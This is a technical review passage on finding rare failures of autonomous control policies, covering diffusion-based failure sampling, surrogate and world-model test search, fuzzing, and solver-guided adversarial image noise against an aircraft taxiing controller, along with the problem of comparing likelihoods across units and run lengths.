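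Worst-case methods can account for persistence in the noise without using probabilities. *TCRL* (2026) limits each perturbation according to the size of the previous one and rules out abrupt changes of direction. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) instead requires that attacked observations be hard for a statistical test to distinguish from normal ones. These limits exclude some implausible noise, but they don't let a tester rank the remaining failures by how likely they are in operation.

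## How are many different failures of one policy found with a limited number of simulations?

A search for the most likely failure usually returns one kind of failure, even if the policy can fail in several ways. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two independent standard normal disturbances, $x_0$ and $x_1$. The system fails when $|x_0| \ge 3$ and $x_1 \ge 3$, so the failures lie in two corners of the plane. The most likely points in the two corners, (3, 3) and (−3, 3), have the same objective value, $J = \tfrac12(9+9) = 9$. An optimiser that has found one of these points cannot improve its result by moving to the other, and all the points between the two corners are safe.

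If the left corner started at −3.2 instead of −3, its most likely point would be about half as likely as the right corner's. A perfect optimiser would then always return the right corner, even though a third of all failures would lie in the left one.

AST has the same limitation because its adversary maximises a sum of rewards. A Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that takes one fixed action in each state, so a perfectly trained adversary can repeat the same run. A tester can train it again with a new random seed, but each restart requires another full search, and nothing steers that search away from the failure already found.

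### Sampling from the failure distribution

Delecki and colleagues treat the task as sampling instead of optimisation. Let $x$ be a whole sequence of disturbances and $\rho(x)$ the safety margin of the run it produces, with a failure whenever the margin is at or below $r_{\text{fail}}$. They aim to sample from the disturbance model restricted to failures:

$$p(x \mid \text{failure}) \propto \begin{cases} p(x) & \text{if } \rho(x) \le r_{\text{fail}} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

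Each kind of failure then appears as often as it would among failures in operation, if the disturbance model is right. The simplest way to sample from this distribution is to run ordinary simulations and keep the ones that fail. For a simulated lunar lander with a failure probability of $5.6 \times 10^{-7}$, this took two billion runs, or 520 days on one processor core, and produced about a thousand failures.

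Their method, Diffusion-based Failure Sampling (DiFS), trains a diffusion model to generate the failures. In training, the program adds Gaussian noise to a disturbance sequence in many small steps until almost nothing of the original remains, and a neural network learns to reverse each step. To generate a new sequence, the program starts from pure Gaussian noise and applies the reversed steps. The network also receives a target margin as an input, so the tester can request a sequence that brings the system within a given distance of failure. The procedure is as follows:

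1. Draw a batch of sequences from the disturbance model (10,000 in these tests), simulate each one and record its margin.
2. Rank the sequences by margin and set a threshold at a fixed quantile, which was the median in most of the tests. Train the diffusion model on the sequences and their margins.
3. Choose target margins at random between the threshold and failure. Generate a sequence for each target and simulate it to find the margin it really produces.
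4. Add the new sequences to the data and retrain the model on all those with a margin at or below the threshold. Then lower the threshold to the same quantile of the new margins.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the threshold reaches the failure level.

The threshold has to fall gradually because the model has no failures to learn from at the start. The lander test had a budget of 100,000 simulations, and 100,000 ordinary runs would contain 0.06 failures on average. Landings near the edge of the pad are much more common, and the model can learn from them what pushes the lander outward.

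The procedure uses the disturbance model only for the first batch, whereas in AST every reward includes the likelihood of the disturbance. If the diffusion model starts to generate too many failures of one kind, no later step reweights the samples to correct the bias. Experiments are therefore needed to check whether the final samples match the true distribution.

### Failure rate and coverage

Delecki and colleagues compared 1,000 samples from each method with 1,000 true failures from ordinary simulation. Coverage is the share of true failures that have at least one generated sample nearby, where "nearby" means no further away than the fifth-nearest other true failure. Density measures how far the samples concentrate where true failures are common, and it can exceed 1. The comparison included AST and the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly fits a simple distribution, here a mixture of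 two Gaussians, to the samples closest to failure. All three methods used the same number of simulations, and the results are averages over five training runs:

| System | Method | Share of samples that fail | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander, 400 noise dimensions | DiFS | 0.667 | 0.876 | 0.653 |
| | AST | 0.912 | 0.031 | 0.113 |
| | Cross-entropy | 0 | – | – |
| F-16, 1,200 noise dimensions | DiFS | 0.687 | 0.981 | 0.886 |
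| | AST | 0.410 | 0.002 | 0.156 |
| | Cross-entropy | 0.424 | 0.341 | 0.742 |

On the lander, AST produced failures more often than DiFS, but its failures covered only 3% of the true distribution. On the F-16, its failure rate averaged 0.41 over the five training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.49. A spread that large means that some of the trained adversaries caused a failure almost every time and the others almost never.

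AST covered only 3% of the lander's failures, but the share of the kinds of failure it found is probably closer to one in two. The failures form only two groups, and in both, a nearly constant offset in the observed position and orientation makes the lander drift off the pad. If the groups are about the same size, a method that reproduced all the variety within one of them would have a coverage of about 50%. The F-16's failures showed no separate groups, and AST covered 0.2% of them. Most of the shortfall must therefore come from AST repeating nearly the same sequence. As in the nine-step example, the most likely path is smoother than a typical failure, so few true failures lie close to it.

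None of the controllers in these tests was a neural network. They were a hand-written heuristic for the lander, an automatic ground-avoidance system for the F-16, a rule-based driving policy, and a standard feedback controller for a pendulum. DiFS needs only the margin of each simulated run, so it can test a neural network without changes. But a trained policy may fail in many small, scattered regions, and these experiments don't show how well DiFS would find them.

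The noise model for the lander draws a new error at each of 200 steps, so it understates the probability of a lasting offset. If the errors were realistically correlated, the same two weaknesses would probably cause failures far more often than once in 1.8 million landings.

### Sensor noise at a road junction

DiFS assumes a fixed starting state. Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, remove this restriction by giving the starting positions and speeds to the diffusion model as an extra input. Their simulated car approaches a four-way junction from the south while another vehicle arrives from one of the four roads. The car follows a fixed driving rule, again without a neural network. The disturbance is the error in the other vehicle's observed position and velocity over 23 observations. Wang and colleagues trained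 a separate model for each road and compared it with ordinary simulation and with the cross-entropy method:

| Other vehicle arrives from | Collisions in ordinary simulation | Diffusion model | Cross-entropy | Coverage, diffusion | Coverage, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 0.000145% | 21.34% | 0% | 0.80 | – |
| North | 0.0757% | 0.48% | 1.30% | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| West | 0.00217% | 0.94% | 0.69% | 0.43 | 0.24 |
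| East | 0.00925% | 1.60% | 1.38% | 0.78 | 0.38 |

The 21.34% rate is an exception, from the case where collisions were rarest. There, the diffusion model was about 150,000 times as efficient as ordinary simulation once trained. When the other vehicle came from the north, the model was only six times as efficient, after 90 hours of training. In three of the four cases, at least 98% of the generated runs were harmless. One reason may be that the other vehicle behaves randomly, so the same sensor errors cause a collision in one run and none in the next. The diffusion model that Warner and colleagues used on the commercial truck planner also produced mostly harmless runs.

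A low failure rate is less of a problem if the samples cover the failures well. At 1.6%, a tester needs about 6,000 simulations to collect 100 collisions, compared with more than a million in ordinary simulation. Coverage is harder to judge. Wang and colleagues could measure it only because they had spent three weeks on a computer cluster collecting true failures, including 707 million runs for the south alone. A tester who could do the same wouldn't need the diffusion model, so those who do need it have no direct way to check which failures it missed.

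### Predicting failures from the training log

When software-testing researchers test trained neural networks, they usually vary only the starting conditions and leave the policy undisturbed after that. Each test is a configuration, such as the positions of parked cars or the initial joint angles of a robot, described by a few dozen numbers instead of several hundred. With so few variables, running the simulator takes most of the computation, so these methods try to predict the outcome of a run without simulating it.

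Training a policy by reinforcement learning often already produces the data for such a prediction, because the policy plays thousands of episodes from random configurations and fails in some of them. *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) describes INDAGO, a tool that trains a small neural network, called a surrogate model, on these episodes to predict from a configuration alone whether the policy will fail. This surrogate replaces the whole simulation, whereas a perception surrogate replaces only the camera.

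INDAGO then searches for the configuration with the highest predicted chance of failure and simulates only that one. One version uses hill climbing, changing the parameter that most influences the prediction at each step. Another uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of configurations and recombines the best ones. Both can start from configurations in which the policy failed during training.

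Biagiola and Tonella tested policies that park a car, keep a humanoid robot from falling, and drive along a track using images from a front camera. Each search proposed 100 configurations. Random configurations caused about one failure in each task. The step-by-step search caused 13 failures in parking, 3 with the humanoid and 11 in driving, while the genetic algorithm caused 27, 4 and 42. The predictor for the driving task was poor by ordinary standards, since only a quarter of the failures it predicted on held-out data were real and it missed 88% of the real ones. It was still useful because a search needs only a rough indication of which changes make failure more likely.

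To measure variety, they grouped the failing runs by the path the vehicle or robot took and calculated how evenly the failures were spread over the groups. The score is 0% if all the failures fall into one group and 100% if every group has the same number. In driving, the step-by-step search scored 87%. The genetic algorithm scored 13%, so its 42 failures were mostly one failure repeated, much like AST's failures on the lander. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) addresses this by making variety among the configurations a second objective of the search.

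When Biagiola and Tonella resumed training on the failing configurations they had found, every policy learned to complete them, so none of these failures came from a physically impossible task.

### Imagined runs

A classifier given only the configuration must predict how several hundred steps of driving will end. *DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the rest of the training log, which records every observation and action, to train a world model, a neural network that predicts how the state changes after each action. The model also learns to imitate the policy. Given a new configuration, it generates several complete runs step by step, without calling the simulator or the real policy.

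At each step $t$ of imagined run $k$, the model predicts the probability $\hat d_{k,t}$ that the run ends there and a failure score $\hat y_{k,t}$ between 0 and 1. The score of configuration $c$ over $K$ imagined runs is

$$s(c) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_t S_{k,t-1}\,\hat d_{k,t}\,\hat y_{k,t}, \qquad S_{k,t} = \prod_{j\le t}\bigl(1-\hat d_{k,j}\bigr)$$

$S_{k,t-1}$ is the probability that the run is still going just before step $t$, so a predicted failure is weighted by how likely the run is to end at that step. Xu and colleagues use the score to rank configurations, not as a probability, because they deliberately show the model more failures than the log contains.

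The DreamTest experiments used the same three tasks as INDAGO, with 50 simulator runs per search, and counted only failures that were not already in the log. The best searches with DreamTest, using the average of ten world models, found 14.5 new failures in parking, 21.5 with the humanoid and 12.2 in driving. The best searches with any other predictor found 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8. The difference for the humanoid could be due to chance (p = 0.10). Random testing found 0.5 in parking.

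The imagined runs helped most where the outcome depended on a long series of actions. When Xu and colleagues skipped these runs and predicted failure directly from the trained model's internal summary of the configuration, ranking quality fell by more than half in driving. It hardly changed for the humanoid, because the starting posture largely determines whether the robot falls. The imagined runs were not very accurate in their details. In driving, where the policy acts on camera images, they sometimes showed the car continuing past the point where it crashed in the simulator. This lowered the failure scores but could still leave the configurations in a useful order, and every candidate was run in the simulator to determine whether it was a failure.

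### Outdated labels and replayed failures

Xu and colleagues also identify two faults in how earlier studies evaluated such tools. The first is that the training log records how the policy performed during training, and a configuration that made the half-trained policy fail may be easy for the final one. When they reran thousands of logged configurations with the final policies, the outcome changed for 2.0% in parking, 7.9% with the humanoid and 10.0% in driving. The parking figure is small only because failures were rare. About three in five of the failures recorded there became successes, so a predictor that matched the log perfectly would have been wrong about most of the failures it reported.

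Improvement during training doesn't explain all the changes. With the humanoid, 439 failures became successes and 406 successes became failures, and in driving, more configurations got worse than better. Biagiola and Tonella note that the simulators for these two tasks are not deterministic, so some of the outcomes probably changed by chance. For this reason, they ran each of their own test configurations ten times and counted a failure only if the policy failed in more than half the runs.

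The other fault is that a search starting from recorded failures can return those same failures. In driving, DreamTest combined with a genetic algorithm produced an average of 36.8 failures in 50 runs, but 33.0 of them were exact copies of failures in the log. The remaining 3.8 fell into about one behavioural group per search. When the same model was used only to rank 3,000 fresh configurations, the search found 12.2 new failures in almost five groups. Xu and colleagues suggest that an accurate predictor can make this problem worse because it keeps the search close to a road known to cause a crash.

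This casts doubt on INDAGO's count of 42 failures in driving, which also came from a genetic algorithm that started from recorded failures. Biagiola and Tonella did compare their tool with plain replay. In parking, rerunning the old failures caused 31 failures, more than either of INDAGO's two best versions. Replay is a sensible regression test that takes little computation, but it can only reveal weaknesses that training has already exposed. Excluding exact copies only partly solves the problem, because a configuration that differs in the fourth decimal place still counts as new. The failures therefore also need to be grouped by behaviour, and the number of groups depends on how finely the tester divides them. Xu and colleagues report results for every number of groups from 2 to 40.

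### Fuzzing

Fuzzing, a standard method in software testing, makes small random changes to inputs and keeps the promising ones for further changes. Pang and colleagues adapted it to trained policies in 2022 with a tool called MDPFuzz. The tool runs the policy from a random starting state and again from a slightly altered one, and uses the difference in total reward as the state's sensitivity. It is more likely to mutate states with high sensitivity. It keeps a mutated state for further changes if the state lowers the reward or leads to an unfamiliar run. MDPFuzz fits two probability models to earlier runs, one for single states and one for pairs of successive states, and treats a run as unfamiliar if its density under these models is low.

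In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) found serious errors in the original MDPFuzz code. In one task, the pool stored the final states of runs instead of their initial states, so many later tests started from a failure or a completed task. Mazouni and colleagues rewrote the tool and tested it on seven tasks, with 5,000 runs per search. A plain fuzzer without the check for unfamiliar runs found at least as many failures as MDPFuzz in every task, and 175% more in the aircraft collision avoidance task. The check also more than doubled the computing time in most tasks.

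Both fuzzers found more failures than random testing in six of the seven tasks. The exception was the lunar lander task, where the policy failed from about 0.5% of starting states, the lowest failure rate of the seven. These failures were clustered, which should have favoured searching near failures already found.

Later results suggest that rare failures are a general difficulty for this method. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) tested policies that failed in between 0.06% and 0.23% of random tests and counted the tests needed to find one failure. For a policy that balances a pole on a cart, random testing needed 492 tests on average and MDPFuzz needed 2,341. For a policy that drives a car out of a valley, random testing needed 2,177 and MDPFuzz needed 96, but the MDPFuzz count excludes 2,000 preliminary runs.

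The reward probably explains the difference. In the pole task, every successful run earns exactly 500 points, so the reward does not distinguish a comfortable success from a narrow one. In the valley task, the reward falls with every step the car needs, and the policy fails if it takes too long, so the reward indicates how close each run came to failure. The miss distance in AST also measures closeness to failure. Lin and colleagues do not use the reward. Their method spreads the tests evenly but begins with the starting conditions that a person would expect to be hardest, such as a cart far from the centre. It found the first failure of the pole policy after 63 tests, but it requires someone to know in advance what makes the task hard.

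### A learned aircraft-separation policy

The searches over starting conditions count failures regardless of how likely each configuration is in operation. *Safety Validation for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Aircraft Separation Assurance* (Guo, Brittain and Wei, 2023) shows the consequences of ignoring likelihood when an adversary acts throughout the run. It tests a neural-network policy that keeps aircraft apart by adjusting their speeds. In each simulated episode, 30 aircraft fly along two crossing routes. A trained adversary controls one, two or five of them, and every 12 seconds it can make each one slow down, hold its speed or accelerate. The rest follow the policy under test.

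The adversary's reward depends only on the distance $d$ to the nearest aircraft, in nautical miles:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } d < 3 \\ \alpha + \delta d & \text{if } 3 \le d < 10 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\delta$ keep the reward between 0 and 1. Guo and colleagues call the method adaptive stress testing, but the reward has no likelihood term, so the search is closer to falsification. With one trained adversary, an average of 2.02 aircraft per episode came into conflict with another aircraft, compared with 1.20 when the adversary chose its speeds at random. With two adversaries, the averages were 3.89 and 2.12. With five, they were 5.30 and 5.20, so training the adversaries made almost no difference.

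This reward does not discourage behaviour that no pilot would show, such as repeatedly changing speed to stay close to another aircraft. Most of the conflicts involved the adversary itself, and perhaps no policy could have avoided some of them by changing speed alone. Conflicts between two aircraft that both followed the tested policy are better evidence against that policy, but they were rare, involving 0.18 aircraft per episode with one trained adversary and 0.17 with one that acted at random.

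Guo and colleagues found a much larger effect when they simulated a more ordinary fault, in which aircraft lose communication and hold their speed. With ten of these and one aircraft acting at random, 7.28 aircraft per episode came into conflict. Losing contact with ten aircraft at once is improbable, but an airline or regulator could estimate that probability from records. The distance-based reward does not distinguish failures caused by common faults from those caused by rare manoeuvres. If the search also used the likelihood of each speed change and each loss of communication, it could rank the failures in order of concern.

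## How can image noise be searched without treating every pixel as a variable?

In the searches described so far, the adversary chose only a few numbers at each step, but a camera image has many more to choose. The taxiing network receives 128 pixels, and even if noise could only lighten or darken each pixel by one fixed amount, every image would have $2^{128}$, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$, noisy versions. Julian and colleagues reduced this choice to one number per step, the most that any pixel may change. Their search algorithm sets this limit, and a program that analyses neural networks finds the change within it that turns the aircraft most.

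### One number per image

The network's last layer is linear, and so is the steering law that follows it. Julian and colleagues therefore merged the two into a single network $F$ that maps the 128 pixels of an image $o$ directly to a rudder command. For a chosen bound $\delta$, the worst change $\tilde o$ to the image solves

$$\max_{\tilde o}\ F(o+\tilde o)-F(o) \quad \text{subject to } \|\tilde o\|_\infty \le \delta$$

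where $\|\tilde o\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any pixel. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a bound of 0.028 allows a change of about 7 levels in an ordinary image with 256 levels of grey. A negative $\delta$ stands for the opposite problem, in which the noise makes the rudder command as small as possible. The sign therefore sets the direction of the turn, and the size sets the strength of the noise.

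Restricting the adversary to extreme images would not weaken it if it could choose any $\delta$. The image affects the aircraft only through the rudder command, so when two noisy images produce the same command, the adversary needs only the likelier one. In this disturbance model, the likelihood depends on $\delta$ alone. As $\delta$ grows from zero, the largest reachable command rises continuously from the undisturbed one. Any command above the undisturbed one that noise can produce at some $\delta$ is therefore the largest reachable command at that $\delta$ or a smaller one. The same argument applies to commands below the undisturbed one. However, the experiments allowed only two to six values of $\delta$, which can exclude the best sequence.

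### Finding the worst image with yes-or-no questions

Marabou, a solver for exact questions about neural networks, finds the image. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) describes the first version as a new implementation of Reluplex, an earlier decision procedure. Each rectified linear unit either outputs zero or passes its input on unchanged. Once the state of every unit is fixed, the network is linear and the problem is easy. The taxiing network has 32 units, so there are up to $2^{32}$, or about four billion, combinations of states. A solver can rule out most of them without examining each individually.

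Julian and colleagues search for the largest rudder command indirectly, by using Marabou to check whether any image change within the bound $\delta$ raises the command by at least $\varepsilon$. Marabou returns either such a change or a guarantee that none exists. The largest possible $\varepsilon$ therefore lies between the highest value for which Marabou finds a change and the lowest for which it rules one out. To narrow this interval, they run ten evenly spaced queries at once, which shrinks it by a factor of 11 each round, compared with a factor of 2 for ordinary bisection.

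If the interval initially runs from 0 to 1, three rounds narrow it to a width of 0.00075, which is below the chosen tolerance of 0.003. Ordinary bisection would need nine rounds. The tolerance is small in practice, because a 20 cm error in the estimated position changes the rudder command by the same amount. The program keeps the image change found for the highest value that returned a "yes" and passes the disturbed image to the controller.

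### Results of the taxiing test

The controller looked reliable before the stress test. Julian and colleagues simulated 100 runs under each of four cloud conditions, at random times between 9 am and 3 pm. The aircraft started up to 5 m from the centreline and up to 20° off course. After 20 seconds, it was 0.29 m from the centreline on average and never more than about 1 m away, and its heading error was below 2° in all 400 runs.

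They then searched for harmful sequences of $\delta$ in two ways. The first was the tree search described earlier, with a value of $\delta$ on each branch instead of a random seed, starting from a single point near the centreline. The second was deep Q-learning, which trains a neural network to predict the total reward following each choice of $\delta$ in each state. Training runs started from random positions, so the resulting adversary can act from any of them. Both searches used values evenly spaced from $-\delta_{\max}$ to $\delta_{\max}$. With only two values, every image receives full-strength noise, and the adversary chooses just left or right. A run ended without failure once the aircraft had travelled 200 m along the runway.

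Julian and colleagues report the log-likelihoods below. The cost $J$, half the sum of the squared standardised noise, follows from them, as explained later.

| Search | Values of $\delta$ | $\delta_{\max}$ | Steps to failure | Log-likelihood | Cost $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 2 | 0.020 | no failure | – | – |
| Tree search | 2 | 0.027 | no failure | – | – |
| Tree search | 2 | 0.028 | 26 | −125.8 | 101.9 |
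| Tree search | 2 | 0.029 | 24 | −123.0 | 100.9 |
| Tree search | 2 | 0.035 | 21 | −147.9 | 128.6 |
| Tree search | 2 | 0.040 | 11 | −98.1 | 88.0 |
| Tree search | 3 | 0.035 | 35 | −215.9 | 183.8 |
| Tree search | 4 | 0.035 | 35 | −213.9 | 181.7 |
| Tree search | 6 | 0.035 | 46 | −249.5 | 207.3 |
| Deep Q-learning | 2 | 0.035 | 28 | −197.2 | 171.5 |
| Deep Q-learning | 4 | 0.035 | 39 | −252.9 | 217.1 |
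| Deep Q-learning | 6 | 0.035 | 27 | −166.7 | 141.9 |

The threshold between 0.027 and 0.028 has not been proven. Marabou's result for each image is exact to within the tolerance, but the tree search covers only some of the possible sequences and may have missed a failure at 0.027.

At a noise level of 0.040, noise that always pushes the aircraft to the left takes it off the runway. At 0.035, the controller corrects the error in time. The tree search found a failure in which the adversary first turns the aircraft to the right and then sharply to the left. With six values of $\delta$, it found another in which the aircraft swung back and forth across the centreline until it left the runway. Applying the worst noise in one direction at every step would have missed both failures.

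Julian and colleagues attribute the longer failures found with three, four and six values to the many weak disturbances that tree search then has to consider. The table also shows that those failures had costs between 182 and 207, well above the 128.6 of the 21-step failure. That failure was available to all three searches, which could have used −0.035 and 0.035 at every step. Deep Q-learning did better than tree search with six values but still did not match the 21-step failure's cost. It took 24 to 36 hours on a desktop computer, compared with one to six hours for tree search.

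### Why random noise did not cause a failure

To check whether the Marabou solver was necessary, Julian and colleagues replaced it with random sampling. At each step they drew 5,000 random image changes within the bound and kept the one that altered the rudder command most, which took about as long as running Marabou. With a bound of 0.035, the aircraft never went more than 5 m from the centreline.

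The number of pixels explains most of this result. With worst-case noise, every pixel pushes the rudder command in the same direction, while with random noise most of the pushes cancel. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) shows that when a classifier's decision boundary is nearly flat around an image of $d$ pixels, random noise typically has to be about $\sqrt d$ times as large as worst-case noise to change the classifier's answer. This also holds when the limit applies to each pixel separately. For 128 pixels, $\sqrt d$ is about 11.

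A rough calculation puts the best of the 5,000 random draws at a fifth to a quarter of the worst-case effect. It assumes that the rudder command depends about linearly on the pixels and that the draws are uniform within the bound. The worst-case effect is then between 15 and 20 standard deviations of the random effect, and the best draw reaches about 3.7. Random sampling at a bound of 0.035 therefore finds about as large an effect as the solver would find at a bound below 0.01, where the aircraft is in no danger. More draws would hardly help, since reaching even half the worst-case effect would take more than $10^{14}$ of them. The gap would be smaller if the network relied on only a few pixels.

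Random sampling works much better when the tester varies only a few numbers. Akinwande and colleagues used a perception surrogate that replaces the pixels with a small set of latent variables. They found most of their failing runs by uniformly sampling starting states and these variables.

### The gap between the centreline dashes

The sequence that tree search found at 0.035 also pointed to a weakness. Fourteen and fifteen seconds into the run, the aircraft crossed the centreline in the gap between two painted dashes, and the same bound on pixel noise allowed a much larger change in the rudder command than before. Julian and colleagues suspected that the network is more vulnerable to noise when no dash is in view. To test this, they started the aircraft at different points along the runway and applied the same adversary. The runs that crossed between dashes reached the edge of the runway,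 while the others stayed on the runway.

They also reconstructed full-size images that would produce the disturbed 128 pixels. Many images would produce the same pixels, so they kept the original scene and changed only its brightness. In the reconstructions, the noise darkens the lines along the taxiway's edges until they are hard to see. The network apparently relies on these edge lines when the centreline gives it little information.

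This finding is probably more useful than the sequence. An engineer can add training images from the gaps, or a second camera on the left wing, which Julian and colleagues suggest as future work. The finding also matters for interpreting later results, because Katz and colleagues proved safety properties of a closely related controller for generated images without added pixel noise.

### Comparing failures of different lengths

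The table lists failures that took between 11 and 46 steps, and ranking them by log-likelihood is less simple than it looks. The reported scores exactly match the normal density over the largest pixel change described earlier, with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.01, provided that the noise is measured in standard deviations. A step at 0.028 then scores

$$-\tfrac12 (2.8)^2 - \log\sqrt{2\pi} = -3.92 - 0.92 = -4.84$$

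and 26 such steps give −125.8. A step at 0.040 scores −8.92, and 11 of them give −98.1. By these scores, the short failure with strong noise is the likelier one.

Read literally, the paper's formula is a density in pixel units, which is larger by a factor of $1/\sigma = 100$, so each step's score rises by $\log 100 = 4.6$. The 26-step failure gains 119.7 and the 11-step failure gains 50.7, which brings their totals to −6.1 and −47.5. The longer failure now ranks as more likely, even though the noise and the aircraft are the same.

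This is the dependence on units noted earlier for sensor readings. A density over lengths in metres has the unit "per metre", so the product of 26 densities has a different unit from the product of 11, and comparing the two is like comparing an area with a volume. *Paradoxes of Probabilistic Programming* (Jacobs, 2021) shows the same error in software for statistical inference. Its example program estimates a person's height, and a coin flip determines whether it takes a measurement into account. The estimate is about 1.81 m when the program works in metres, but about 170 cm when it works in centimetres.

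The choice of units can also change what a search looks for. In pixel units, a step without noise adds 3.7 to the total score, and any step with noise below about 0.027 still raises it. An adversary trained on that score can raise it by postponing the failure. Of the four failures that tree search found at 0.035, the 46-step one has the highest cost but would have the best score. Measuring in standard deviations has a weaker, opposite effect, because every step then lowers the score by at least 0.92, even without noise.

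Jacobs solves the units problem by replacing each density with the probability that the value falls in a small interval. Probabilities have no units, so the choice between metres and centimetres no longer matters. The interval's width still matters when the paths have different lengths. Halving it makes the 26-step failure $2^{15}$, or about 33,000, times less likely relative to the 11-step one. Saad (2026), in *Bayes Rule for Conditioning Probabilistic Programs*, objects more generally that probabilities obtained from such shrinking intervals need not combine into one coherent distribution. Saad's alternative requires a single observed quantity, defined the same way for every run.

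A fixed horizon achieves something similar for the taxiing test. The tester gives every run the same number of steps, say 50, and treats those after the failure as noise-free, as in the earlier remedy for sensor noise. Both totals then contain 50 densities, and a change of units adds the same constant to each:

| Log-likelihood | 26 steps at 0.028 | 11 steps at 0.040 |
|---|---|---|
| Run stops at failure, in standard deviations | −125.8 | −98.1 |
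| Run stops at failure, in pixel units | −6.1 | −47.5 |
| 50 steps, in standard deviations | −147.9 | −133.9 |
| 50 steps, in pixel units | 82.4 | 96.3 |

A log-density can be positive because a density, unlike a probability, can exceed 1. With the fixed horizon, the 11-step failure's log-density is higher by 13.9 in either unit, which makes that failure about 1.1 million times as likely. The tester does not need to simulate the extra steps, because 13.9 is also the difference between the two costs $J$, 101.9 and 88.0.

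Some earlier versions of AST avoided the problem by using the Mahalanobis distance as the penalty, as Koren and colleagues and *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) do in their crosswalk example. The distance has no units and is zero for the expected disturbance, but it still penalises large errors too little, as described earlier.

Fixing the horizon removes the effect of units, but the result still depends on the assumption that noise is independent from step to step. In the searches with two values, the strength of the noise is the same at every step. If the noise comes from something that lasts for the whole run, such as a dirty lens, the model should count that strength only once. The cost is then 3.9 for the long failure, at strength 0.028, and 8 for the short one, at 0.040, which makes the long failure about 59 times as likely. Which failure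 to examine first therefore depends on how long such noise lasts on a real camera.

### Access to the network's weights

The taxiing test uses Marabou, which requires every weight of the network, so the black-box access that Lee and colleagues had to ACAS X would not be enough. A regulator or customer who receives the controller only as compiled software could not run the test.

Needing the network's weights is hardly an obstacle for the developer, who already has them. The network's size is a bigger obstacle, since an exact solver may be far too slow for a large vision network.

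The method does not really need an exact solver. If an approximate attack finds a sequence of images that takes the aircraft off the runway, that is still a real failure. The tester loses the guarantee that no stronger image change exists at a given step, but that guarantee has limited value here because the tree search may miss the harmful sequence anyway.

*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) divides the work this way for larger networks. A learning algorithm, the "director", chooses the direction in which to push the policy's choice of action. A separate routine, the "actor", then computes an image change that pushes it that way. Atari games have at most 18 actions, so the director chooses far fewer numbers than there are pixels. Sun and colleagues prove that at least one optimal attack always pushes the policy as far as the bound allows in the chosen direction.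 For a controller with a single steering output, the only directions are left and right, as in the taxiing test. The method also needs the policy's weights, but not a model of the environment.

*BadWAM* (2026) applies image noise to current robot policies, changing each pixel by at most 0.06 and using at most 16 queries each time the robot replans. The noise it finds is more concentrated than random noise and follows the edges in the image more closely, much as the taxiing noise acted on the painted lines. Failed runs accumulated larger changes in action than successful ones, which suggests that many failures came from gradual drift rather than a single bad command.

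A tester can also search over a few state variables instead of the pixels. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) works backward from the failure states to find all the states from which the closed loop will fail, using a simulator to supply the image for each state. This method finds ordinary images that mislead the controller, but does not cover noise added to them.

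### Worst-case noise scored as ordinary noise

A more serious objection is that the likelihood depends only on the largest change to any pixel. A faint random speckle and a pattern designed to turn the aircraft therefore have the same likelihood if their largest changes are equal.

Suppose that each of the 128 pixels has independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. In about 48% of images, at least one pixel changes by more than 0.028. But the worst-case pattern changes nearly all the pixels by 0.028, each in the harmful direction. If all 128 reach the bound, the independent model gives that image a penalty of $128 \times 3.92 = 502$, whereas the taxiing test assigns it 3.92. In practice, electronic noise in the camera would never produce such an image, let alone 26 in a row.

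The independent model may still preserve the ranking of failures. If every worst-case pattern changes nearly all the pixels by the full bound, the model multiplies each penalty by about 128, so with a fixed horizon the order of the failures stays the same. Only the absolute likelihoods lose their meaning, which means they can't show whether a failure is probable enough to worry about.

Image noise can come from the scene as well as the camera's electronics. Julian and colleagues mention skid marks, puddles that reflect light and spots of paint, all of which change many pixels together. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) compares fully worst-case noise with the worst noise an adversary can choose within $m$ random directions out of $d$. When the noise is restricted this way, a linear classifier withstands about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as much of it, measured by the total length of the noise vector.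 For 8 directions out of 128, the factor is 4. Mostly random noise can therefore still be dangerous, but it has to be considerably stronger than the bounds in the table.

Neither reply shows that a real skid mark would cause the failures the search found. The reconstructed images look somewhat like a taxiway with worn edge lines, which makes the weakness plausible. To estimate its probability, a tester would need a disturbance model of the marks and reflections themselves.

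### Gradients through the closed loop

Tree search finds by trial and error whether a push to the left at a given step will help cause a failure later. If the tester can differentiate the whole control loop, one backward calculation gives this information for every step. *Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component* (Yaghoubi and Fainekos, 2018) develops a search that uses such derivatives for controllers that contain neural networks.

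Their method first simulates a run and finds the moment $t_*$ at which the state came closest to violating the requirement, together with the nearest violating state $z_*$. It then reduces the distance between the two. In discrete time, the calculation is

$$\lambda_{t_*} = s_{t_*} - z_*, \qquad \lambda_t = A_t^{\top}\lambda_{t+1}, \qquad n_t \leftarrow n_t - \eta\, B_t^{\top}\lambda_{t+1}$$

The matrix $A_t$ describes how a small change in the state $s_t$ alters the next state, and $B_t$ does the same for the disturbance $n_t$. The vector $\lambda_t$ measures how a small change in the state at step $t$ would affect the distance to failure. The step size of each update is $\eta$. After each update, the program clips the disturbance to its permitted range and simulates the run again.

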